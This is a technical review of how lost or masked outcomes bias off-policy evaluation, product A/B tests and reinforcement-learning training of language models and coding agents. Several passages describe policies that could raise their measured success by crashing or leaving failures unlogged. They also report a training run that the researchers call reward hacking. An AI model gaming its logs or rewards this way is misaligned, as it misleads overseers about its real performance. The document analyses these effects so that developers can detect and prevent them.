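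If missingness depends directly on the reward, the algorithm uses the auxiliary variable as a shadow variable. The regret still grows roughly as √T, but the guarantee is much weaker when some outcomes are rarely logged, because it includes a term proportional to the lowest logging rate raised to the power −1.5. If the logging rate of failures dropped from 30% to 3%, this term would grow about 32-fold. The algorithm learned successfully in a simulation of 100,000 rounds, but with logging rates between 50% and 100%, well above the 30% at which policy C logs its failures.

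### Judging a new policy from an old policy's records

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. Wang and colleagues consider cases that drop out midway, so that the reward, the next state and everything afterwards are missing. They prove that an analyst can safely use the surviving steps alone if earlier records explain the dropout. If dropout depends on the missing data, the estimate can be biased.

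The correction weights each surviving step by 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the probability of dropping out given the state, action, reward and next state. It estimates λ using a shadow variable, and the family of functions chosen for λ must include the true one.

In a simulation, high rewards made dropout more likely. With 1,000 records of up to ten steps each, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.61 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 82% of runs. With 500 records, they contained it in 90% of runs, because the additional data narrowed the intervals without removing the bias. The two weighted versions had average errors of 0.02 and 0.003, and their intervals contained the true value in 94% and 93% of runs.

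The hospital data came from intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 72% of them had incomplete records, mostly because they left intensive care early. The shadow variable was an earlier score of the patient's consciousness. Weighting changed the estimated values of four treatment policies by only 1% to 2%, and the correct values are unknown.

To test the method against a known answer, the researchers deleted parts of 4,490 complete records. One learned policy had an estimated value of 2.16 on the full data and 1.44 on the surviving steps. Weighting raised the estimate to 2.23, close to the full-data value, but with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 3.68. The dropout made all four policies look worse but left them in the same order. This is unsurprising, since all four estimates used the same damaged records and the dropout depended on the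 patients' condition. AI agents differ in that each policy generates its own sessions and can lose a different share of them.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* deals with rewards that are missing while the next state is still on record. This happens when a patient skips a questionnaire but the hospital continues to record lab results. The next state, S′, serves as the shadow variable. From the steps with logged rewards, the method learns a "bridge function", b, of the state S, the action A and the next state, such that:

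E[b(S, A, S′) | R, S, A] = R

The average of b over the possible next states therefore equals the reward R. The method then uses b to fill in the missing rewards. This is valid if, for a given state, action and reward, the next state has the same distribution whether or not the reward reached the log. The next state must also be informative enough to distinguish the rewards, which it isn't if it looks the same after a success as after a failure.

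In the main simulations, the method had the smallest error whether 20%, 40% or 80% of rewards were missing. The hospital test used data from 13,943 sepsis patients with fully recorded rewards, from which the researchers removed low rewards more often than high ones. AI developers should expect bias in the same direction when failed sessions are missing from the log.

| Rewards missing | Value from the full data | Bridge-function estimate | Estimate that ignores the missing rewards |
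|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.54 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.81 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.33 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.76 |

The bridge function's estimate was almost exact when a fifth of the rewards were missing, but it was more than twice the correct value when four-fifths were missing. With four-fifths missing, a version of inverse-probability weighting gave an estimate of 11.91, which was slightly worse than making no correction for the missing rewards. The value from the full data also changes because the policy under evaluation gives lower doses after a missing reward.

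### Retraining against the corrected estimate

These methods let a policy affect how many outcomes go missing. If the records include a command that often exhausts a laptop's memory, the methods can account for a new policy that runs it more often. But they assume a fixed rule for how the chance of logging depends on the situation, the action and the outcome. Mahrooghi and colleagues assume that each action has an unchanging distribution of rewards and losses. An analyst could treat A, B and C as three actions, but then every retrained model would be a new action with no records.

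*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* assumes that the old and new policies share the same missingness rule. It also limits how much more often the new policy may take any action than the old one did, and this limit becomes stricter at later steps. The old records would not cover a retrained agent that finds a new way to crash.

Both off-policy papers evaluate policies rather than train them, and Wang and colleagues leave training to future work. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) computes policies, but for a problem in which features of the situation, such as a patient's heart rate, are missing. It guarantees a nearly optimal policy only if the assumption about why those features are missing is correct.

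An outdated correction can still favour the wrong policy. Suppose a developer measures policy A's logging rates perfectly, at 98% for successes and 80% for failures, and uses them to weight the logs of all later policies. The result depends on which denominator the developer uses.

| Policy | True success rate | Weighted successes divided by all weighted logged sessions | Weighted successes divided by sessions started |
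|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| C | 55% | 76.5% | 55% |

Dividing by the weighted logged sessions still ranks C first, so training would still push towards it. Wang and colleagues' estimator takes this form in a one-step problem. Dividing by the number of sessions started gives the right answer for all three policies, because a failure contributes 0 whatever its weight and each policy logs 98% of its successes. This no longer holds if a failure scores −1, as in *DAPO*. The average scores, still divided by sessions started, would be 0.20 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.38 for C.

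A developer could instead use a shadow variable to re-estimate the correction after each round of training. But training would then reward any change in behaviour that breaks the shadow variable's assumption. In the example of undone changes, a policy could raise its corrected success rate from 55% to 74% by crashing before it saved its work.

### Crashes that leave no record

If a certain kind of crash always destroys the session's record, such sessions have zero chance of being logged, and their weight, which is one divided by that chance, is undefined. These methods assume this never happens. Mahrooghi and colleagues assume that every action has a nonzero chance of a logged outcome at each value of the auxiliary variable. Wang and colleagues assume a minimum chance of logging, to avoid what they call "pure dropout". The bridge-function method requires the chance of logging to be strictly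 between 0 and 1 for every combination of state, action and reward.

An analyst could formally meet this condition by grouping crashes with other failures, some of which are logged. But this assumes that the shadow variable behaves the same way after a crash as after a logged failure, and that assumption failed when crashed agents left nothing to undo.

A crash can also remove the next state, which the bridge function needs. Wang and colleagues' method can handle that loss, but its shadow variable must be recorded before the crash or by a separate system. Task difficulty, for example, can be recorded at the start, but it would be a poor choice if harder tasks use more memory, because difficulty would then affect crashes directly.

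The two off-policy papers also differ in what they estimate. Wang and colleagues estimate the value a policy would have if nobody dropped out. This makes sense for a patient who recovers and goes home. But if an agent's own command kills the session, the estimate would include reward for work the agent never finished. Wang and colleagues object to giving dropouts a large negative reward, because the result can depend heavily on the size of the penalty. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the developer can avoid choosing a penalty by scoring the killed session 0, like any other failure.

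## Randomised product experiments distorted by lost data

In a randomised product experiment, often called an A/B test, a company assigns users by chance to the existing version of a product (the control) or a changed version (the treatment) and compares the two groups. Chance assignment makes the groups alike apart from the change, but their records may still not be comparable, because the change can also affect which records reach the analysts.

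Lost data distorted Microsoft's test of a new design for the screen that asks Skype users to rate a call. Ratings were 8% higher in the treatment group, an increase that Gupchup and colleagues describe as surprisingly large. They traced it to a bug that stopped the treatment version from submitting poor ratings, so telemetry loss in the two groups differed by 13%. Microsoft fixed the bug, repeated the experiment and found no statistical difference between the designs.

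The repeat makes this unusually clear evidence, because the apparent gain disappeared once the logging worked. If Microsoft had trusted the first result, it would have shipped a bug that hid bad calls and counted it as an improvement. Here and in the experiments below, engineers accidentally changed what data was lost, and no learning system exploited it. But a policy can learn to hide its failures only if its behaviour can affect what gets logged, and these experiments show that ordinary product changes can affect it.

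### How large the error is

Suppose a share l of a group's records goes missing. The average over all the group's records is then:

full mean = (1 − l) × observed mean + l × lost mean

Rearranging this gives the error in the observed mean:

observed mean − full mean = l × (observed mean − lost mean)

The error in a measured average is the share of records lost multiplied by the difference between the averages of the records that arrived and those that didn't. Suppose the two designs at Skype were equally good, the control lost no ratings, and the treatment lost 13% of its ratings. To explain the whole 8% rise, the lost ratings would need to have averaged about 46% of the mean of all ratings, including the lost ones. If that mean was 4 out of 5, the lost ratings would have averaged about 1.9, as one would expect if a bug dropped poor ratings.

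An experiment compares two groups, each with its own error. Let g be the gap between the observed and lost means, and let T and C stand for treatment and control. The error in the observed difference is:

l_T·g_T − l_C·g_C = (l_T − l_C)·g_C + l_T·(g_T − g_C)

The first term on the right comes from unequal loss rates, and the second from unequal gaps, which can arise when the treatment affects lost sessions differently from recorded ones. Both terms are zero if records go missing completely at random, in Rubin's sense.

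Gupchup and colleagues call the two terms in their formula correlation bias and interaction bias. The formula gives the difference between the groups over all records, including the lost ones, but an analyst can compare only the records that arrived. Their "bias" is therefore the correction to add to the observed difference, and it has the opposite sign to the error above.

Unequal loss can also make a change look worse than it is. Microsoft tested whether people opening OneNote for the first time would use it more if they had to swipe through one introductory screen instead of three. The one-screen group had about 4% more recorded new users but lower engagement. The three-screen version had a bug that stopped it from sending data when a user abandoned the introduction, so its least interested users were missing from the comparison. If those users never opened OneNote again, their engagement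 was zero, and leaving out 4% of the three-screen group would make an equally good one-screen version look about 4% worse.

Across all OneNote users, the same experiment showed no mismatch in numbers and higher engagement in the treatment group, so the two analyses gave opposite results. When Microsoft fixed the bug and repeated the experiment, neither analysis showed an improvement.

In both cases, engineers could fix the bug and rerun the test, but not when Skype tested four settings meant to improve video on slow connections. The settings with a lower bandwidth threshold exposed calls to harsher network conditions, which also prevented more records from uploading. Loss rates differed by only 0.7% between the best and worst variants, but Gupchup and colleagues judged the comparison invalid. Because the treatment had caused the loss, they could only rely on measures that the loss didn't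 affect.

Experiments of this size can detect very small effects, so even a difference of 0.7% can matter. Suppose a quality score averages 4 among recorded calls and 2 among lost ones, and the loss rates differ by 0.7 percentage points. The first term of the formula is then 0.007 × 2, or 0.014 points. With a million calls in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0014 points. The false effect is about ten times as large, so it would almost certainly be statistically significant.

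A treatment can also change the results by recovering data that the control loses. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of a new way to deliver notifications to Skype's iPhone application. The new method kept the application awake for a few seconds longer, which gave it more time to upload its stored records. The experimenters had expected no effect on calls, but several measures of call quality changed, including the share of attempted calls that connected. Measures based on records from users' phones were invalid, while those based on server records remained valid. If the recovered records come mostly from bad sessions, the product will appear to fail more often even when only its reporting has improved.

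### Equal loss rates can hide an effect

When both groups lose the same share of records, the first term of the error is zero but the second may not be. Suppose each group loses 10% of its calls, and 90% of the recorded calls succeed in both. If 30% of the lost calls succeeded in the control group and 10% in the treatment group, the success rates across all calls are 84% and 82%. The treatment is two percentage points worse, but the recorded calls show no difference.

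This concern arose in Skype's test of a new video decoder for mobile phones. The test showed no significant change, with about 30 million observations in each group and no apparent problem with the data. Further investigation showed that more than 10% of the video records were missing because the uploader gave them low priority. Gupchup and colleagues then simulated the missing calls, assuming that they had been poor and that the new decoder had made them either 5% better or 5% worse.

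| Measure | Observed change | Simulated best case | Simulated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that connected | −0.04% | −0.04% | −0.04% |
| Duration of video | +0.02% | +0.11% | +0.09% |
| Time the video was frozen | −0.03% | −2.47% | +2.43% |
| Average video bitrate | −0.04% | −0.54% | −0.68% |

The share of connected calls barely moved because it came from an event with little loss. Freeze time could have fallen or risen by about 2.5%, so Microsoft marked the experiment as inconclusive. The range depends on the assumed 5%, which has to come from laboratory tests or engineering judgement. The ends of the range also aren't strict limits, unlike the worst-case bounds on a success rate. The simulated bitrate falls in both cases, so the two simulated results don't bracket the observed change.

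The researchers tested how much data loss Skype's experiments could tolerate when the loss rate was the same in each group. They repeated the simulation with loss rates from 0% to 20% and a range of assumed effects on the missing calls, looking for the rate at which restoring the lost data would reverse a decision to release a change. That rate varied with the measure and the type of phone, but 5% was low enough for most experiments. Microsoft therefore marked a measure as invalid if it relied on an event with more than 5% loss. The researchers set no tolerance for loss rates that differ significantly between groups.

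An AI developer couldn't just adopt the 5% limit, because it came from Skype's data and an assumed range of effects on lost calls. A policy trained on the log could lose mostly failed sessions, and then even a small loss would matter. If a policy succeeds in 90% of its sessions and the log is missing 5% of them, all failures, its observed success rate is 94.7%.

Lost data can also prevent analysts from finding the right sessions to compare. When Skype tested sound quality for people using headsets, it recorded users' ratings reliably but often lost the event showing that a caller had a headset, so analysts couldn't tell which calls belonged in the comparison.

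### Two ways to count lost records

Analysts can apply a limit on loss only if they know how many records should have arrived. Gupchup and colleagues describe two ways to find out. One, the anchor method, pairs each record from a user's device with a more reliable record from a server. Skype's server, for example, helps set up every call and loses almost none of its own records. If it lists 1,000 call participants and only 970 matching records arrive from their devices, the loss rate is 3%.

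The method can't count a session that never reached the server. Skype could use it for established calls but not for all attempted calls, which left out some of the worst failures. The method also needs a server record that corresponds to the event being counted. Skype asked for ratings after only a random subset of calls, so a call record on the server didn't show whether a rating should have followed.

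The sequence method needs no server record. The device keeps a counter in its permanent storage, raises it by one at the start of each call and attaches the number to that call's record. If the server receives numbers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, the gap implies that 4 and 5 went missing, a loss rate of two in seven.

This method can't detect losses at either end of a sequence. If call 8 crashes and the user never opens the application again, no later number arrives to reveal the gap. A device that never sends anything has no sequence. These missed losses would matter for an AI assistant, because a user may well give up on it after a bad failure. Reinstalling the application also resets the counter, so the analysis has to detect resets.

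Gupchup and colleagues ignored sequences of fewer than five numbers because short ones gave poor estimates. They needed at least two weeks of data to cover enough users, but many Skype experiments lasted only days. The cut-off can also bias a comparison if the treatment changes how many calls people make, because the treatment then affects which users have sequences long enough to be included.

They compared the methods on more than a billion established calls. The sequence method consistently gave lower loss rates, by less than 0.3% on desktop computers and about 0.7% on mobile devices. The mobile difference is as large as the one that invalidated the video-bandwidth test. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend the anchor method wherever a suitable server record exists, but neither method shows how the missing sessions ended.

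### The sample-ratio test

A simpler check uses only the number of users in each group. A sample ratio mismatch is a difference between the planned and recorded sizes of the groups that is too large to blame on chance. Suppose a company assigns users to two groups with equal probability and records 99,000 in the control and 97,000 in the treatment. It expected 98,000 in each, so the chi-square statistic is:

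(99,000 − 98,000)² / 98,000 + (97,000 − 98,000)² / 98,000 ≈ 20.4

If the assignment and logging worked properly, a value at least this large would occur by chance about six times in a million. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* (2020) sets the warning threshold at a probability of 0.0005. With 196,000 recorded users, a gap of about 1,540 would trigger a warning. The number of users matters as well as the ratio, because 99 users against 97 would give a statistic of only 0.02.

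Microsoft doesn't reveal results until the experiment passes this test. *Frequently Asked Questions*, on Lukas Vermeer's website about sample ratio mismatches, shows why with a real experiment that had an equal split. The treatment page took about five seconds longer to load, which interfered with the tracking. A "conversion" here means that a visitor took the action the company wanted.

| Group | Visitors | Conversions | Conversion rate | Difference from control |
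|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9,463 | 235 | 2.48% | |
| Treatment, as recorded | 7,681 | 193 | 2.51% | +1.18% |
| Treatment, if the missing visitors did not convert | 9,463 | 193 | 2.04% | −17.87% |

The slow page appeared to do slightly better than the control, but its records contained 1,782 fewer visitors. If those visitors left while the page was loading, the slow page reduced conversions by almost a fifth. The last row is a worst case, since some missing visitors may have converted without leaving a record. It also assumes that the two groups started at exactly the same size.

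Mismatches are common even at companies that look for them. Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, drew on experiments at four companies and in more than 25 products. About 6% of experiments at Microsoft had a mismatch. At LinkedIn, the figure used to be about 10% for analyses restricted to users who met some condition, such as visiting the changed page. *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that both companies had already spent several years removing causes of mismatches.

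These figures don't measure how often lost failures distort an experiment, because many mismatches have other causes. A bug may assign too few users to one group, or the company may start one version later than the other. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, on the same website, lists possible causes from the assignment of users to the final analysis. Several resemble the ways in which an AI agent could lose its failed sessions:

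- A new feature crashed an application on an older operating system, and the crashes destroyed the records. The mismatch led the team to the bug.
- A slower version gives users more time to leave before it generates a record.
- If a company sends only one group to a new address, some of the redirects fail and those users never appear.
- A version that generates more records is more likely to have at least one reach the server, so it appears to have more users.

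The missing users are sometimes the most engaged ones. When MSN increased the number of items in a slide show from 12 to 16, recorded engagement fell and the treatment group had fewer users than expected. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that some people had used the slide show so heavily that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. After engineers adjusted the filter, the shortfall disappeared and the experiment showed a large rise in engagement.

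A mismatch can also come from records that should have been removed. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a treatment at eBay that slowed the site in one country. The bot filter looked for visitors who did too much in a short time, and the delay slowed many bots enough to pass as people. The imbalance in that country was about 11%. The test can therefore show that something went wrong, but engineers still have to find out which records are missing or should have been removed.

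### How much imbalance to tolerate

At eBay, the usual tests produced too many warnings because, with millions of users, they detected differences of 0.1% that the company regarded as normal. Checking repeatedly during an experiment also raised the chance of a false alarm. Nie and colleagues replaced the usual tests with a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks, and built in a tolerance for small imbalances.

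They compared the methods on 519 long-running experiments and counted a warning as correct if the groups differed by more than 1%. The share of correct warnings rose from 28% to 95%, while both kinds of test detected about 48% of the imbalances. Many of the missed imbalances were in small samples, where a difference of more than 1% can easily be due to chance.

The tolerance makes sense for a company that runs hundreds of tests a day, but it leaves some damaging losses undetected. With eBay's published initial settings, the test can give a warning only if a group's share of users is more than half a percentage point away from the plan. A 0.7-point difference in loss rates moves a 50% share by less than 0.2 points, so it would not trigger a warning, however many users took part. A split of 99,000 users to 97,000 would also trigger no warning, although it would under Microsoft's threshold.

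A developer worried about lost failures would therefore need a stricter test than one worried only about broken assignment. The right tolerance depends on how bad the lost sessions are and how small an improvement the developer wants to measure, so the developer can't set it from a count of users alone.

### When every user is still on record

The sample-ratio test usually counts users, and a user is counted if at least one record arrives. Suppose each group has 100,000 users who start ten sessions each, and 80% of sessions succeed in both groups. If half of the treatment group's failed sessions are missing from the log, that group's observed success rate rises to 88.9%. Almost every user still has at least one recorded success, so the two groups remain nearly equal in size and the test does not detect the loss.

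Counting sessions as well as users might reveal the loss, but the expected ratio of sessions between the groups is uncertain because randomisation doesn't control how often users return. A better assistant might need fewer sessions to finish the same work, or it might encourage people to use it more. An analyst who sees 10% fewer sessions in the treatment group can't tell from that alone whether users started fewer sessions or more sessions went unrecorded.

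A change in user behaviour can produce the same pattern. In an experiment on MSN's home page, the treatment opened links in a new browser tab, and the home page's average loading time rose by 8.32%. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the treatment group had loaded the page 7.8% fewer times. People in the control group returned to the home page with the back button, and it reloaded quickly because the browser had saved a copy. These quick reloads were missing from the treatment group's average, which was therefore higher, because the home page stayed open in its old tab.

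They recommend reporting the numerator and denominator of every ratio separately, then dividing the data until the analyst finds the part that changed. For an AI assistant, the most useful counts would be sessions started, successes logged and failures logged. Every started session should have exactly one outcome, so the number of outcomes should equal the number of starts. A simple count of sessions has no such expected value to compare against. This again uses the anchor method, which works only if the record of each start survives.

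Restricting the analysis to certain sessions can create the same problem. In an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing, analysts separated users who had seen extra links below a search result from those who hadn't. Visits per user rose in both groups but not overall. The treatment had stopped some users from seeing the links. These users were less active than the others who saw links but more active than those who didn't, so moving them from one group to the other raised both averages. A developer who compares only completed sessions takes the same risk, because the policy can affect which sessions are completed.

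### Policies with no control group

The sample-ratio test needs at least two concurrent groups and a known plan for dividing users between them. A developer who gives each new policy to everyone has only earlier data for comparison. If the number of recorded users falls after an update, the cause might be lost sessions, a public holiday or a competitor's new product. Cursor retrains its model as often as every five hours, which would make the cause even harder to identify because usage also changes during the day.

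Bandit algorithms try several options at once, but they change how often they choose each one as rewards arrive. *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that the expected split depends on the algorithm and the data it has seen so far. To calculate that split, an analyst would need a detailed history of the algorithm's decisions, not just the final counts. If lost failures make an option look better, the algorithm will choose it more often, so an unusually large group could result from the loss.

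Even with a proper control group, a developer can miss a gradual change if the control is always the previous policy. Suppose each update causes the log to lose another 0.5% of users, and the developer tests every new policy against its predecessor with about 98,000 recorded users in each group. The expected gap is about 490 users, far below the 1,540 needed for a warning under Microsoft's threshold. After ten updates, the log is missing nearly 5% of users, though each policy probably passed its test. Keeping a random share of users on the original policy would reveal the accumulated loss, as long as the missing users had left no other records.

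## Training experiments that leave out unfinished attempts

A model in training can adapt to lost records, unlike anything in the product experiments. The best-studied case is an answer that runs too long. To save time and memory, the trainer limits the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model can write in its answer. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it leaves no final answer to check.

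The trainer can treat the truncated answer as wrong, mask it, or apply a penalty that grows as answers approach the length limit. Unlike a crashed product session, a truncated answer stays on record, so researchers can track how many answers each rule leaves out as training proceeds.

### The case against punishing long answers

*DAPO* first followed the usual rule of penalizing every truncated answer while training the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems. It then masked these answers so that sound reasoning was no longer penalized for its length. This made training more stable and raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, from 30% to 36%, averaged over 32 attempts.

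Other experiments support the objection. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) generated new endings for truncated attempts at DAPO's problems. Its results suggest that a substantial share of the attempts scored as incorrect were on the way to a correct solution. *DLER* (2025) found that under a length penalty, all 16 attempts at many problems exceeded the target length and scored zero, so the model learned mostly from easy problems with short answers. The model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. *Kevin* (2025), a project on writing code for graphics processors, added a length penalty to the reward of a 14-billion-parameter model. After 10 training steps, the model no longer wrote out its reasoning, and its reward collapsed.

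DAPO's graded penalty is milder. For an answer of L tokens, it is:

- 0, if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if L is above 20,480

The trainer adds this length penalty to the reward for correctness, which is +1 or −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and a correct answer that ends exactly at the limit earns 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. A truncated answer has no conclusion to mark as correct, so it earns −1 for correctness and −1 for length, a total of −2. Truncation is therefore worse than a short wrong answer if the trainer keeps truncated answers in the update, but better if the trainer masks them, because a masked answer receives no penalty.

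Adding the graded penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. The system already included masking and another change, so the result doesn't show which of the two rules for long answers would do better alone.

### Three rules at one limit

The clearest evidence that masking can reward unfinished work comes from He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters under a limit of 8K, or about 8,000, tokens. At first, about 40% of its answers hit the limit. For any one problem, they split the model's accuracy into two factors:

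overall accuracy = share of answers that finish × accuracy of the finished answers

These are the quantities N, D and S from the theory of logged outcomes, with truncated answers in place of lost sessions. A model can raise its overall accuracy by finishing more often or by being right more often when it finishes.

The main training run scored truncated answers 0 and kept them in the update. Overall accuracy rose during the first 100 steps, mainly because far fewer answers were truncated. The accuracy of finished answers fell sharply over the same period and then recovered slightly. One likely reason is that attempts at hard problems, which used to be truncated, now finished, and many gave wrong answers.

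He et al. wanted to improve the finished answers, not just shorten them, so they compared this rule with two kinds of masking. These three rules correspond to the three treatments of dropped rollouts in the theory. All three runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and sampled 16 answers per problem.

| Treatment of truncated answers | Share of answers truncated | Accuracy of finished answers | Overall accuracy |
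|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 and kept | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Scored 0, then masked | Between the other two | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Removed before scoring | Rose steadily | Rose | Fell |

When truncated answers were removed before scoring, the model finished fewer answers and solved fewer problems within the limit. A developer who saw only the finished answers would have recorded steady progress. For example, if the share of finished answers fell from 60% to 50% while their accuracy rose from 60% to 66%, overall accuracy would drop from 36% to 33%. He and colleagues write that the result appears to be "a form of reward hacking", meaning that the model raised its reward without doing what its trainers wanted.

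The theory also explains the middle row. Scoring truncated answers 0 before masking them leaves the finished answers with a positive total advantage, which pushes the model towards finishing.

The researchers then tested the three models on the 2024 AIME with up to 32K tokens, enough for nearly every answer to finish. All three had the same accuracy. Removing truncated answers had therefore raised the accuracy of finished answers in training without making the model better or worse at mathematics. He and colleagues suggest that the model failed to improve because the growing number of truncated answers left fewer answers to learn from. That could explain the lack of progress at 32K, but not why more answers hit the limit.

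Punishing truncated answers did little of the feared damage here. By the end of the 8K stage of the main run, the model's average answer on the AIME had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, but its accuracy with 32K tokens available was similar. Once the trainers raised the limit, answers grew both longer and more accurate. The final recipe therefore doesn't mask truncated answers. *PAEC* (2026) also gave truncated answers no positive reward, under a limit of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of answers hit that limit at the start of training, and the share then declined.

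### From 8K to 32K tokens

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with answer limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage they started two runs from the same model, one that masked truncated answers and one that gave them a negative reward.

Masking clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of answers were too long at the start. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking did better. The table gives the scores, in percent, after the last stage, 32K. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems, and v5 and v6 are versions of it.

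| Treatment of truncated answers in training | Tokens allowed in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Punished | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masked | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Punished | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The mathematics results are weak evidence on their own. Liu and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a 2024 AIME score averaged over 64 attempts, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the gap at 32K is only 1.2 points. The gap of about 3 points on the newer programming problems is more convincing, and all eight comparisons favour punishment.

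On the two mathematics tests, doubling the limit from 32K to 64K raised the masked model's scores by 2.2 points each and the punished model's by 1.6 and 1.3. Some of the masked model's disadvantage at 32K therefore probably came from answers that hit the limit. But it still didn't overtake the punished model at 64K, so its longer answers brought no advantage in accuracy. On the newer programming problems, the higher limit didn't narrow the gap.

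Liu and colleagues found a benefit from masking truncated answers at an 8K-token limit, but He and colleagues did not. Both groups tested their models with up to 32K tokens, and both began with many truncated answers. Liu and colleagues started from a stronger model, so the difference may come from the models rather than the masking rule.

In experiments on two Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters, masking also helped much more with an 8K limit than with a 20K limit. Compared with ordinary training, it led to shorter answers at 8K but longer ones at 20K. When the models hit the 20K limit, they were often repeating themselves endlessly, whereas they were more likely to still be reasoning when they hit the 8K limit. The shorter answers at 8K show that masking doesn't inevitably lead to the rising truncation seen in He and colleagues' experiment.

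A calculation suggests why masking helps less as the limit rises. Let p be the chance that a truncated answer would have been correct with more room. With rewards of 1 and 0, punishment values the answer at 0, which is too low by p. Masking values it at the baseline, b, which is off by the difference between b and p. Masking is therefore more accurate only if p is above b/2.

Suppose b is 0.6. If half of the answers truncated at 8K would have been correct, masking is off by 0.1 and punishment by 0.5. If only 5% of those truncated at 32K would have been correct, masking is off by 0.55 and punishment by 0.05. These errors assume that the trainer cares about what the model could do with a higher limit. If users will face the same limit, an unfinished answer is worth 0 to them, so punishment is accurate.

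### Masking some answers or all of them

In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on programming problems and masked varying shares of the truncated answers. The more they masked, the faster answers got longer and the closer their average length came to the limit. With 30% of the eligible answers masked, answer length grew about as fast as with every truncated answer masked.

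Full masking made performance rise quickly, then fall and settle at a lower level. Masking fewer answers delayed the first peak but made it higher. More masking also made the model's answers to the same problem more alike, which gives reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to compare. The later fall could come from this loss of variety, from answers running close to the limit, or from both.

The 30% result counts against the idea that answers grow only because the model is avoiding punishment. Under full masking, the model gains from hitting the length limit whenever p, its chance of success if it finishes, is below the baseline, b. If the trainer masks only 30% of truncated answers and scores the rest 0, hitting the limit is worth 0.3b on average, so the model gains only when p is below 0.3b. With a baseline of 0.5, the threshold drops from 50% to 15%. If this incentive were the only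 cause, growth should have slowed, because the model would have gained from hitting the limit in far fewer situations. Li and colleagues also observe that answers from Qwen3 models tend to grow during training anyway.

Their own method, MicroCoder-GRPO, masks a truncated answer only if all of these conditions hold:

- The answer is correct or incomplete, so the trainer has no wrong result to punish.
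- Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, which excludes simple repetition.
- A random draw selects it, with a probability that the trainer sets in advance.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this method under a 4K-token limit solved 23.3% of LiveCodeBench problems with 4K tokens and 24.0% with 8K. A comparison model trained without masking solved 20.4% at both lengths. On medium-difficulty problems, raising the limit from 4K to 8K increased the first model's score from 14.4% to 17.8%, so at least some of its capacity for longer answers was useful. The method also changes how randomly the model samples its answers during training, so masking may not explain the whole improvement.

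### Agents that run out of time

The same choice arises for agents that work through many steps. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, built with the Agentica team, that fixes bugs in real software projects. The reward is 1 if the repaired code passes a selection of tests and 0 otherwise. In a method they call "compact filtering", the trainers mask every session that fills the model's context, reaches the maximum number of steps or passes a 20-minute time limit.

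Their first reason, the opposite of DAPO's, is that a session might earn a reward it doesn't deserve. An agent may fix the fault in its first ten steps without realising it, then edit unrelated files until it runs out of steps. If the tests still pass, a reward of 1 would reinforce the aimless edits along with the repair. With masking, the agent earns a reward only if it deliberately submits its work, which should encourage it to test that work first. Their second reason is that the agent did less thinking at each step and took more steps.

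In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, compact filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. In a masked run, the average response got shorter while the number of steps rose. The main model, also trained with compact filtering, improved in 200 training steps from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The agent got credit only for submitting a repair that passed the tests, so it couldn't have raised this score by leaving its failures unfinished.

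This is good evidence that masking can coexist with real improvement, but weaker evidence that no failures were going unpenalized. More steps per session could mean more thorough work, but they also bring the agent closer to the step limit, where failure carries no penalty. Together AI doesn't report what share of sessions hit a limit, which would show whether that happened. Trainers also use masking outside software repair. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks overlong sessions to keep training stable.

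Giving unfinished sessions a reward of 0 can also make training collapse. Early in the training of *SWE-Master*, about 20% of sessions ran out of tokens or turns before the agent submitted anything, so they received no reward. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. The researchers tested the code these sessions left and found that 24.3% of the sessions had already fixed the fault. The agents had kept rechecking their repairs, or had written tests so strict that their own code couldn't pass.

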